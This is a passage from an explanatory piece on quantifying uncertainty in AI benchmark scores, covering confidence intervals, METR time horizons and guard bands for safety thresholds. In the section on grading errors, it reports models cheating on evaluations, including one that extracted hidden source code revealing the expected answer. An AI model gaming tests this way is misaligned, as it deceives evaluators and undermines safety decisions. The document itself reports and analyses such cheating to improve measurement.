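The interval now runs from about 1.4 to 12.6 points and excludes zero. The developer ran no extra tests, and the two scores are unchanged.

Wang applied this method to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, as with 2.9 and 3.4 in the example. Someone who has only two published scores on the same test can therefore use the ordinary standard error as a rough estimate of the paired one. Wang also found that most of the error that remains after pairing typically comes from the runs, so repeating them can reduce it much further. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison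 of single runs, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and enough repetition.

Miller uses the same theory to calculate in advance how many items a test needs. A test needs 969 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the 5% significance level, assuming typical variances and no variation between runs. Many tests of advanced abilities have a tenth as many items.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

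The range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score depends on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when there are few items or the score is close to 0 or 100%.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and a computer, solved 49 of them. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02 / 50), or about 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from 94% to 102%, which exceeds the maximum possible score of 100%. The lower end is also too high, because a model with a true rate of 92% would still solve at least 49 out of 50 about one time in 12.

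The mistake is to calculate the standard error from the observed score, which makes it shrink towards zero as the score approaches 100%. Edwin Wilson proposed a better method in 1927. For each possible true rate, it calculates the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A true rate of 90% implies a standard error of 4.2 points, so a score of 98% is 1.9 standard errors away and 90% stays in. A true rate of 89% implies 4.4 points, so 98% is just over 2.0 away and 89% drops out. With *p* for the score and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

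(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For a score of 49 out of 50, the interval is 89.5% to 99.6%. For 124 out of 200, it is 55.1% to 68.4%, almost the same as the usual interval of 55.3% to 68.7%. The choice of method therefore matters little for larger tests with scores that are not close to 0% or 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the observed results many times, also contained the true rate too rarely. Wilson's intervals and simple Bayesian ones contained it close to 95% of the time, even for very small tests. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of items above which the usual method is safe. The Wilson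 and Bayesian methods are just as easy to apply and do no worse on large tests, so an evaluator may as well always use one of them.

The simplest Bayesian method uses the same prior as the earlier examples, which treats every true rate as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the analyst's belief follows a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, and any statistics program can find the range that holds its middle 95%. For a score of 49 out of 50, that range is 89.6% to 99.5%. The prior affects the range more on a test this small than on one with 200 items.

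Bayesian methods are most useful for small tests with a more complicated structure. In the simulations, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian method, because it assumed the same kind of distribution that had generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

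Paired comparisons on small tests need similar care. Astra solved all 46 physics problems that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, plus three more. If the two models were equally good, each of those three problems would be equally likely to favour either model, and all three would favour the same model one time in four. Astra's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better. The paired formula would put the lead at 1.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.07 instead of 0.25.

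One of those three problems also shows how much a result can depend on a single run. Opus repeatedly reached its output limit and failed the problem, but solved it in a separate test without web access. To save time and money, Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each setting, and they warn readers about the resulting statistical error.

All of these intervals depend on the assumption that the items are independent. But the collection includes a set of linked problems in electronic structure, and one of the weaker models made an early sign error that spoiled its answers to several of them. The 50 problems therefore provide somewhat less information than 50 unrelated ones would.

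### Models of item difficulty

In AI 800-3, NIST recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item from all the results together. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model solves an item satisfies

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty,

and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. A model that solves an item of average difficulty 62% of the time would solve an item one unit harder 38% of the time. Since the results of all 22 models help to locate each item's difficulty, the method can estimate each model's generalized accuracy more precisely. On GPQA-Diamond, its intervals were narrower than those from averaging several runs, which were in turn narrower than those from the usual formula.

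The method gains precision by making extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that an item that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, apart from differences in overall ability. If one model is unusually good at chemistry and bad at physics, the equation doesn't fit it. NIST says that the method gives similar scores to simple averaging when the statistical model is well specified, and that analysts can partly check from the data whether it is. Wang is more sceptical about estimating difficulty, and cites two earlier studies in which closely related methods worked poorly. When a model's answers vary a lot between runs, a single failure is weak evidence that the item is hard.

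Difficulty estimates can also be compared with the question writers' difficulty labels. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relation between these labels and how hard the questions were for AI models. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the labels are wrong. An evaluator who only wants an interval for one model's score doesn't need difficulty estimates and can use Wilson's method, which makes fewer assumptions.

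### When the choice of quantity matters more than the interval

All these methods estimate how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. That is the wrong quantity for many uses, and choosing the right one can change the result by much more than the width of any interval.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

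| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (± 1.5) | 92.4% (± 4.3) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (± 1.7) | 80.5% (± 6.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (± 2.6) | 63.0% (± 7.6) |

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the two figures are 15 points apart, while the 95% interval for the single-try score extends less than 2 points either way. A company that wants to automate a routine task without checking the output would learn little from the narrow interval around 95.6%. The gap between Astra and Opus also grows from 6.6 to 29.4 points.

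Readers can't calculate the second column from the first. If every answer from Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. The true figure is much higher because most of its mistakes are on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. To measure consistency, an evaluator needs several answers to the same question. If five out of six answers are correct, the single-try score is 83%, but the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is 1/3. Kelly and colleagues multiply these chances across the four variants and average the results over the families. To calculate the intervals, they resample whole families because variants of one question aren't independent.

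These percentages also illustrate the problem of defining the wider population of items. A question was kept only if at least one model in a calibration group had failed it. The scores therefore describe easy questions that some AI models are known to get wrong, and the tested models would probably do better on easy questions in general.

When an attacker can try repeatedly, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. In the SWE-bench runs, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt with one agent program. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. A defender and a customer would reasonably quote different figures from the same results.

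### What the estimates cost

Most of these calculations need only data that the evaluator already has, and the rest require extra runs.

| Estimate | Data needed | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for one score (independent items marked right or wrong) | score and number of items | none |
| Interval for a score with partial credit | result on each item | none |
| Clustered standard error | result on each item, with group labels | none |
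| Paired comparison | both models' results on the same items | none |
| Standard error for benchmark accuracy | at least two results on each item | at least one |
| Chance that all *k* attempts succeed, or at least one does | at least *k* results on each item | at least *k* − 1 |

Extra runs can be cheap. Astra's full run on the 50 physics problems, in which it solved 49, cost $116, so four more would have cost about $465. They would have shown how reliably Astra solves those 49, but they wouldn't have reduced the uncertainty from using only 50 problems.

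Long agent tasks are more expensive. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), an evaluation of agents on complete physics research projects, reports a mean cost of $26.91 and a mean time of 1.73 hours per attempt for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. At that price, running 50 tasks five times would cost about $6,700, and running the 969 items in Miller's example once would cost about $26,000 per model.

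A single run is also least reliable on such tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, describes one task on which the same model, starting from an identical state, scored 0, 0.679 and a score in between across three runs. Longer tasks give an early difference more chances to change what the agent does later.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 long tasks and the agent solves 12. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 39% to 78%. If half the variance comes from differences between runs of the same task, unlimited repetitions would only reduce the margin from about 21 points either way to about 15. Some evaluators hope that very hard tasks can make up for having few tasks. Wang accepts this for a first success on a famous open problem, where one result is impressive by itself. Once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, the ordinary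 statistics apply again. Wang suggests getting more information from each attempt than a pass or fail, for instance by examining how the agent solved the problem.

Extra runs are worthwhile if they could change a decision or if the evaluator wants to measure consistency. Before running anything, the evaluator can estimate the likely precision from published results. Qiu used results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the error would grow if the tasks came from fewer projects. For tests with tasks from two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems.

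Readers who have only the score and the number of items can calculate an interval for one model if the items are independent and marked right or wrong, but not if the test gives partial credit. Miller points out that Meta, in its Llama 3 report, applied the right-or-wrong formula to fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide, and ignored the groups in reading tests, which makes them too narrow. With item-level results and group labels, a reader could correct both mistakes. If two developers publish results for the same items under the same identifiers, anyone can make the paired comparison. This is how Wang analysed so many models without running them all. Readers can tell how consistent a model is only if the evaluator ran each item more than once and published every result.

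## How error bars can mislead and what to report with them

A standard error covers only the variation the evaluator has modelled, usually chance in the choice of items and in the model's responses. Critics of routine error bars object that other errors are often larger and a narrow interval can make a flawed score look trustworthy.

Suppose weak tools make a test understate a model's success rate by 5 points. With 200 tasks and a standard error of 3.4 points, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 69% of the time. Increasing the test to 800 tasks makes the interval more misleading. It is half as wide but still 5 points too low on average, so it contains the true rate only about 17% of the time.

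### Errors that the interval leaves out

If test items have leaked into a model's training data, the model may recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose 30 of the developer's 200 tasks had leaked and the model solved all 30. It would then have solved 94 of the other 170, or 55%, so the leak would have raised its score by nearly 7 points, or two standard errors.

Evaluators can look for leaks by comparing results on public and private tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this for its "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR (2026) left them out, most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 0.8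 standard errors. Leakage probably wasn't the cause. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at the optimisation problems among them.

An evaluator can also understate a model's ability by giving it poor instructions, tools or settings. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at a temperature of zero, a drop about five times the standard error of its score. Other choices seem to matter less. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR tried the commercial agent programs Codex and Claude Code in place of its own and found no significant differences. Understating a model's ability is especially worrying in tests of dangerous abilities because it makes the model look safer than it is.

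Faulty answer keys and graders can push a score in either direction. Researchers at Princeton University found that grading mistakes in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, made some agents look overconfident when they were confident and right. After the researchers removed the tasks with known mistakes, almost every agent scored better on measures of how well it predicted its own success.

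Graders can also pass work that should fail. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed passing runs on its tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If the same share of the developer's 124 passes were illegitimate, the score would fall to 52%, a drop of 10 points, or three standard errors. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent program. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR wrote that its measurement of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

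The largest errors can come from a test that measures something other than what its name suggests. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, which isn't true of much real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their employees' work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam, an investor, inferred the longer horizons from an index of other benchmarks instead of using METR's measurements, but sampling error could hardly explain a factor of 33.

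These problems are a good reason to check a test before refining its error bar, as the decision-dependent view recommends, but a weaker reason to leave the error bar out. A reader who sees only "62%" learns nothing more about leaks or faulty grading, and doesn't get the one part of the uncertainty that the evaluator could easily calculate.

### METR's time horizons

METR publishes a 95% interval with each time horizon and has studied what those intervals omit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

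The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. For a task of length *t*, the model's probability of success *p* satisfies

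log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*(log *h* − log *t*).

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which randomly redraws the roughly 80 families of similar tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. This accounts for the choice of tasks, for similarities within families and for variation between runs.

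The intervals are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. If its success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, its horizon would be 40% longer, or nearly 17 hours. A handful of long tasks is too few to distinguish between those two rates. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

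In March 2026, METR listed the main sources of error and estimated their effects on recent models.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Covered by the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 in both directions | yes |
| Shape of the fitted curve | alternatives lower it by up to 35% | no |
| Errors in the human times | correction might lower it by about 30%, but possibly by 0 to 60% | no |
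| Decision to include public tasks | excluding them lowers it by 40% for Opus 4.6, with little change for most models | no |

The shape of the fitted curve can cause a model's estimated time horizon to fall when its performance improves. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to fit a few surprising failures on easy tasks, so it became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

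METR also found a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated its recent time-horizon estimates. Metavert reports that the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The original interval did not account for the possibility of such a mistake.

The human times are another weak point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. By METR's own analysis, about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, also treats the human times as known and warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

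The effect of errors in the human times depends on whether they are random or systematic. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors that differ from task to task largely cancel. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

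The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizons take to double, is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, much as a paired comparison removes the effect of a hard set of items. But if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, the error would differ between short and long tasks and could also distort the trend.

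Nguyen and Fithian question whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI equally well at every length. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Readers can't learn this from an interval around each horizon.

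METR concluded that reasonable alternative analyses mostly lower the recent estimates but generally keep them inside the published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to cover most of the errors it didn't model, which weakens the objection to error bars in that case. But it was that wide because METR had so few long tasks. Adding tasks would narrow the interval without making the human times more accurate.

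In May 2026, METR added a warning that this suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. According to Faisal, the new suite includes much longer tasks, the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and most of the human times are estimates. Errors in those times therefore probably matter more than they did in March.

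### Adding judged errors to the statistical one

Measurement laboratories judge how large their systematic errors could be and include those estimates in the stated uncertainty. UKAS calls an evaluation of uncertainty "Type A" if the laboratory calculates it statistically from repeated observations, and "Type B" if the laboratory uses other information, such as earlier data, manufacturers' specifications and experience with the instruments. The laboratory then combines both kinds by root sum of squares, the method NIST prescribes for its own staff.

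Suppose the developer thinks that grading mistakes and unrepresentative tasks could shift its score in either direction, and is 95% sure that the shift is no more than 10 points. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points. Combined with the standard error of 3.4, the total is

√(3.4² + 5²) ≈ 6.0 points.

Doubling this gives a range of about 50% to 74%, compared with 55% to 69% for sampling error alone. The probability that the true rate exceeds 65% rises from 0.19 to 0.31.

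The judged error matters even more for the larger test. With 800 tasks, the standard error from sampling is 1.7 points, but the combined standard error is still 5.3. Including the judged error raises the probability of exceeding 65% from 0.04 to about 0.29. A developer that considers a missed danger 20 times as bad as needless safeguards would then apply the safeguards, whereas it would skip them if it looked only at sampling error.

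Root sum of squares works only for independent errors. If the two errors always rose and fell together, UKAS would add them, for a total of 8.4 points. The method also assumes that a score is as likely to be too high as too low, which is often wrong for AI evaluations. Suppose the only concern is that better tools would raise the score by between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. The developer should then raise its best estimate by 5 points, to 67%, and include a judged standard deviation of 2.9, for a total standard deviation of 4.5. The model then has about a 0.67 probability of exceeding the limit, which a wider error bar still centred on 62% would hide.

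A range that includes errors estimated by judgment also lacks the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval. Nobody can show that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value, because that depends on how good the judgments are. The evaluator should therefore publish the statistical and judged parts alongside the total, so that a reader who thinks 5 points is too small for the judged part can substitute another figure.

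Error bars are often too small. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared physicists' past measurements and recommended values with later, more precise ones. The stated uncertainties were consistently too small, and Henrion and Fischhoff saw a parallel with the overconfidence psychologists find when they ask people for probabilities. In 1941, for example, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, with a stated margin of 4, but it was about 16 too low.

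Those physicists used instruments and methods that others had studied for decades. An AI evaluator judging a new test of a new model has much less experience to draw on. If the developer's 5 points should be 10, the combined uncertainty is 10.6 points instead of 6.0. Evaluators can check such judgments against how far earlier results moved after corrections. For instance, METR's correction to its fitting method lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

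### How people read error bars

Readers can also misinterpret an interval that the evaluator calculated correctly. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually draw error bars that extend one standard error on either side of the score, often without saying so. That range contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does. A 95% interval is about twice as wide.

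Plotting one standard error instead of a 95% interval can reverse the impression a chart gives. For the two models that solved 124 and 138 of the same 200 tasks (62% and 69%), bars of one standard error would run from 58.6% to 65.4% and from 65.7% to 72.3%. They don't overlap, so the second model looks clearly better. The 95% intervals, about 55% to 69% and 63% to 75%, overlap a good deal, so the models look as if they could be equal.

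Neither impression is reliable. Because the two models attempted the same tasks, the interval for the 7-point lead can be paired, and it excludes zero even though the long bars overlap. If the models had attempted different tasks, the interval would include zero, despite the gap between the short bars.

Requiring that error bars not overlap is too strict a test for a difference between two scores, even when the scores are independent. If each has a standard error of 3.4 points, a difference of about 9.4 points is significant at the 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches about 13.3 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is 1.41 times that of one score. Requiring the intervals to separate in effect uses a factor of 2 instead.

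Researchers also misread error bars. *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (Belia, Fidler and colleagues, 2005) reports an online study of 473 people who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience or medicine. Participants saw two averages with error bars and adjusted the figure until they judged the difference to be just significant at the 5% level. The results suggested that many had severe misconceptions. They didn't adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, and many seemed to think that the bars should just touch. For independent results of equal precision, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.006, while bars of one standard error that just touch correspond to about 0.16. Participants also failed to appreciate that it matters whether the two averages come from the same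 people. In AI evaluation, the equivalent is whether two models attempted the same items.

Arawjo proposes drawing the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out towards the 99.9% interval, so that readers don't see its ends as sharp boundaries. He bases this on experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), in which people drew more accurate inferences from such plots than from bar charts with error bars. When comparing two models, it is simpler to print the interval for the difference. Arawjo objects to drawing standard errors as error bars but wants authors to keep reporting the numbers, so his position is compatible with Miller's advice to put them in parentheses.

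People who misread error bars may still make better decisions with some information about uncertainty than with none. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants in three experiments played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each time, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting was worthwhile if the probability of freezing was above one in six.

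In a road-salting experiment, participants who saw the probability of freezing along with the forecast temperature salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't, compared with those who saw only the temperature. They also trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but participants who received both the advice and the probability did best. For an AI evaluation, this supports reporting "below the threshold" together with the probability that this claim is wrong. However, the participants had an easier task than most readers of AI reports, because they knew the exact costs and could learn from many repeated decisions.

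*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that stating uncertainty only slightly reduced people's trust in numbers and their source. This may reassure any evaluators who fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw one did regard the figures as less certain. Most of the drop in trust came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, while numerical ranges had less effect.

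A small loss of trust can be appropriate if the result is unreliable. Readers are worse off if a narrow interval makes them trust a score more even though the evaluator has ignored larger errors.

### A specimen report

UKAS's model wording for a laboratory result gives the measured value, its uncertainty, and a sentence on how the laboratory calculated the range and what coverage it provides. UKAS advises giving the uncertainty to no more than two significant figures in most cases. An AI evaluator can follow the same pattern and add what the interval omits. In a report with many scores from similar tests, the second paragraph below need appear only once. For 124 successes in 200 tasks, the text might read:

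> The model solved 124 of 200 tasks (62%), with one attempt at each. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of this kind is 55% to 68% (Wilson's method). The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's responses, and assumes that the tasks are independent. It does not account for grading mistakes, leaked tasks, differences between these tasks and real attacks, or the effect of more time or better tools. The evaluators are about 95% sure that these together would shift the result by no more than 10 points in either direction. Including this judgment widens the range to about 50% to 74%. The evaluators put the probability that the true success rate exceeds the 65% limit at about 0.3. The result for each task is available under an anonymous label.

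## Comparing a score with a safety threshold

People on both sides of the reporting debate agree that uncertainty matters when a score is close to a limit. But a developer can report "62%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 69%" and still ignore the interval, declaring its model below a 65% threshold because 62 is less than 65. Measurement laboratories prevent this with a decision rule, which specifies in advance how to account for uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit.

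JCGM's guide to conformity assessment, the work of checking whether something meets a requirement, defines two mistakes. False acceptance means passing an item that breaks the limit, and false rejection means failing an item that meets it. A developer that falsely accepts a model leaves out safeguards the model needs, while one that falsely rejects a model adds safeguards it doesn't need. JCGM notes that false acceptance is also known as a "false positive", because the item passed. AI researchers who think of a dangerous-capability test as an alarm would call the same mistake a false negative, so "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are less ambiguous.

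### Simple acceptance and guard bands

Under the rule that JCGM calls simple acceptance, an item passes whenever the measured value is within the limit. The developer's model would pass with up to 130 successes in 200 tasks, so it passes with 124. If a result is exactly on the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%.

A guard band reduces the chance of false acceptance by making the model score some distance below the limit. According to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a band of 1.645 standard uncertainties keeps that chance to at most 5% for a single limit and normally distributed errors. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the band is

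1.645 × 3.43 ≈ 5.6 points,

so the score must be no higher than about 59.4%. The standard error is slightly larger at that score than at 62%, and the most tasks the model can solve and still pass is 118, or 59%. With 124, it fails.

The table shows how often models with different true success rates would pass a 200-task test under each rule.

| True success rate | Correct result | Passes under simple acceptance | Passes with the guard band |
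|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | pass | over 99% | 89% |
| 60% | pass | 94% | 41% |
| 66% | fail | 41% | 2% |
| 70% | fail | 7% | under 0.1% |

The guard band nearly eliminates false acceptance, but it also fails most models with a true rate of 60%, which don't need the safeguards. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) warns that a pass-or-fail rule that lowers one risk always raises the other. A more precise test can lower both risks. With 800 tasks, the band shrinks to 2.8 points, and a model with a true rate of 60% passes about nine times out of ten. A score of 62% would then narrowly pass.

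Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to ignore uncertainty, saying that they accept the risk. UKAS replies that nobody can accept a risk of undefined size. In its example, an item measures 0.5 against a permitted range of −1 to +1. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. The probability that it conforms falls to 37% if the uncertainty is 2, and to 8% if it is 10. Simple acceptance, which compares the measured value directly with the limits, passes the item in all three cases. UKAS therefore permits simple acceptance only when the uncertainty is limited. If the developer set such a limit by requiring two standard errors to be no more than 2 points, it would need about 2,300 tasks before it could compare a score directly with 65%.

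UKAS also rejects ignoring uncertainty when making a decision and then reporting it alongside the result. Readers may be able to work out the risk afterwards, but the laboratory made its decision without considering that risk. A developer could follow the always-report view and still ignore uncertainty when deciding whether a score meets a safety threshold.

These rules cover only the errors included in the standard uncertainty. JCGM assumes the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows of, but AI evaluators often can't make those corrections. If the developer includes the judged error of 5 points from the specimen report, the total uncertainty rises to about 6 points, the guard band grows to 10 points, and the highest passing score falls to about 55%. Running 800 tasks would then raise that limit only to about 56%.

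### The cost judgment in a guard band

Choosing the 5% in UKAS's rule amounts to choosing how much worse a missed danger is than needless safeguards. Accepting a model when the chance of a missed danger is below 5% makes sense if a missed danger is 19 times as bad. The earlier cost calculation used a ratio of 20 to 1, so its margin of 1.67 standard errors, or 5.7 points, is almost the same as the margin under UKAS's rule. If a missed danger were only twice as bad, the margin would be about 1.5 points and a score of 62% would pass.

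ILAC lists several common bands, and each implies a different ratio. Simple acceptance implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. A band of two standard uncertainties, ILAC's own rule from 2009, keeps the chance of false acceptance below 2.5%, which implies a ratio of at least 39. Three standard uncertainties imply a ratio above 600. The strictest band listed is six standard uncertainties, which would require a score of about 44% or less on 200 tasks.

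A developer that uses one of these bands because it is standard therefore accepts someone else's view of how serious the possible mistakes are. JCGM describes the choice of acceptance limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of mistakes. For a dangerous ability, many of those consequences fall on people outside the company, which is a good reason to publish the ratio along with the band.

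If a regulator sets the band as a fixed number of points, the protection varies with the size of the test. A 5.6-point band limits the chance of false acceptance to about 5% with 200 tasks, but to about 20% with 50. A band set as a multiple of the standard error keeps the risk constant and rewards developers for running larger tests.

ILAC expects the laboratory and the customer to agree on the rule before measurement, because the same result can pass with one band and fail with another. A developer that had already seen its score of 62% could make a good case for a band of 1.5 points, even if it could just as reasonably have chosen 5.6 points before the test.

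### Who bears the burden of doubt

Guard bands can also protect against wrongly finding that a limit was exceeded. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more. JCGM calls this guarded rejection and writes that people often use it when they want clear evidence before taking a negative action. Anti-doping laboratories also favour the athlete by adding a margin to the permitted concentration of some substances.

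The laboratory in an earlier example did the same when it reported a model as below 65% unless its score was significantly higher. The model could solve up to 141 of 200 tasks without being reported as dangerous. If the 5% guard band were below the threshold instead, the limit would be 118. For any result from 119 to 141, the outcome depends on whether somebody has to show that the model is dangerous or the developer has to show that it isn't.

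Courts and traffic police put the burden on the accuser because punishing an innocent person is a serious wrong. A model has no comparable claim to the benefit of the doubt, although its developer and users lose something if it is restricted needlessly. The developer also controls the test. Counting doubt against the model gives the developer a reason to measure well, because it could otherwise pass by running a small or weak test. These are strong arguments for guarded acceptance when the safeguards are not too burdensome. They are weaker when the only available safeguard is to stop developing the model, because false rejection then does far more harm.

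Some rules have more than two outcomes. Under ILAC's version, with a band of two standard uncertainties, a score below about 58% would be a pass, one from 58% to 65% a conditional pass, one from 65% to 72% a conditional fail, and anything higher a fail. The developer's 62% would be a conditional pass. This label is more informative than "below the threshold", but the developer still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* explicitly leaves open what to do after an inconclusive result. UKAS gives examples of rules that prescribe a retest, which is sensible for an AI model if the developer keeps the safeguards in place in the meantime.

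### How AI developers handle inconclusive results

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, called for a kind of guard band: a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold, measured by how far a model had been scaled up. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict how wide it should be. The company instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, which kept the burden of proof on Anthropic but no longer set a numerical buffer.

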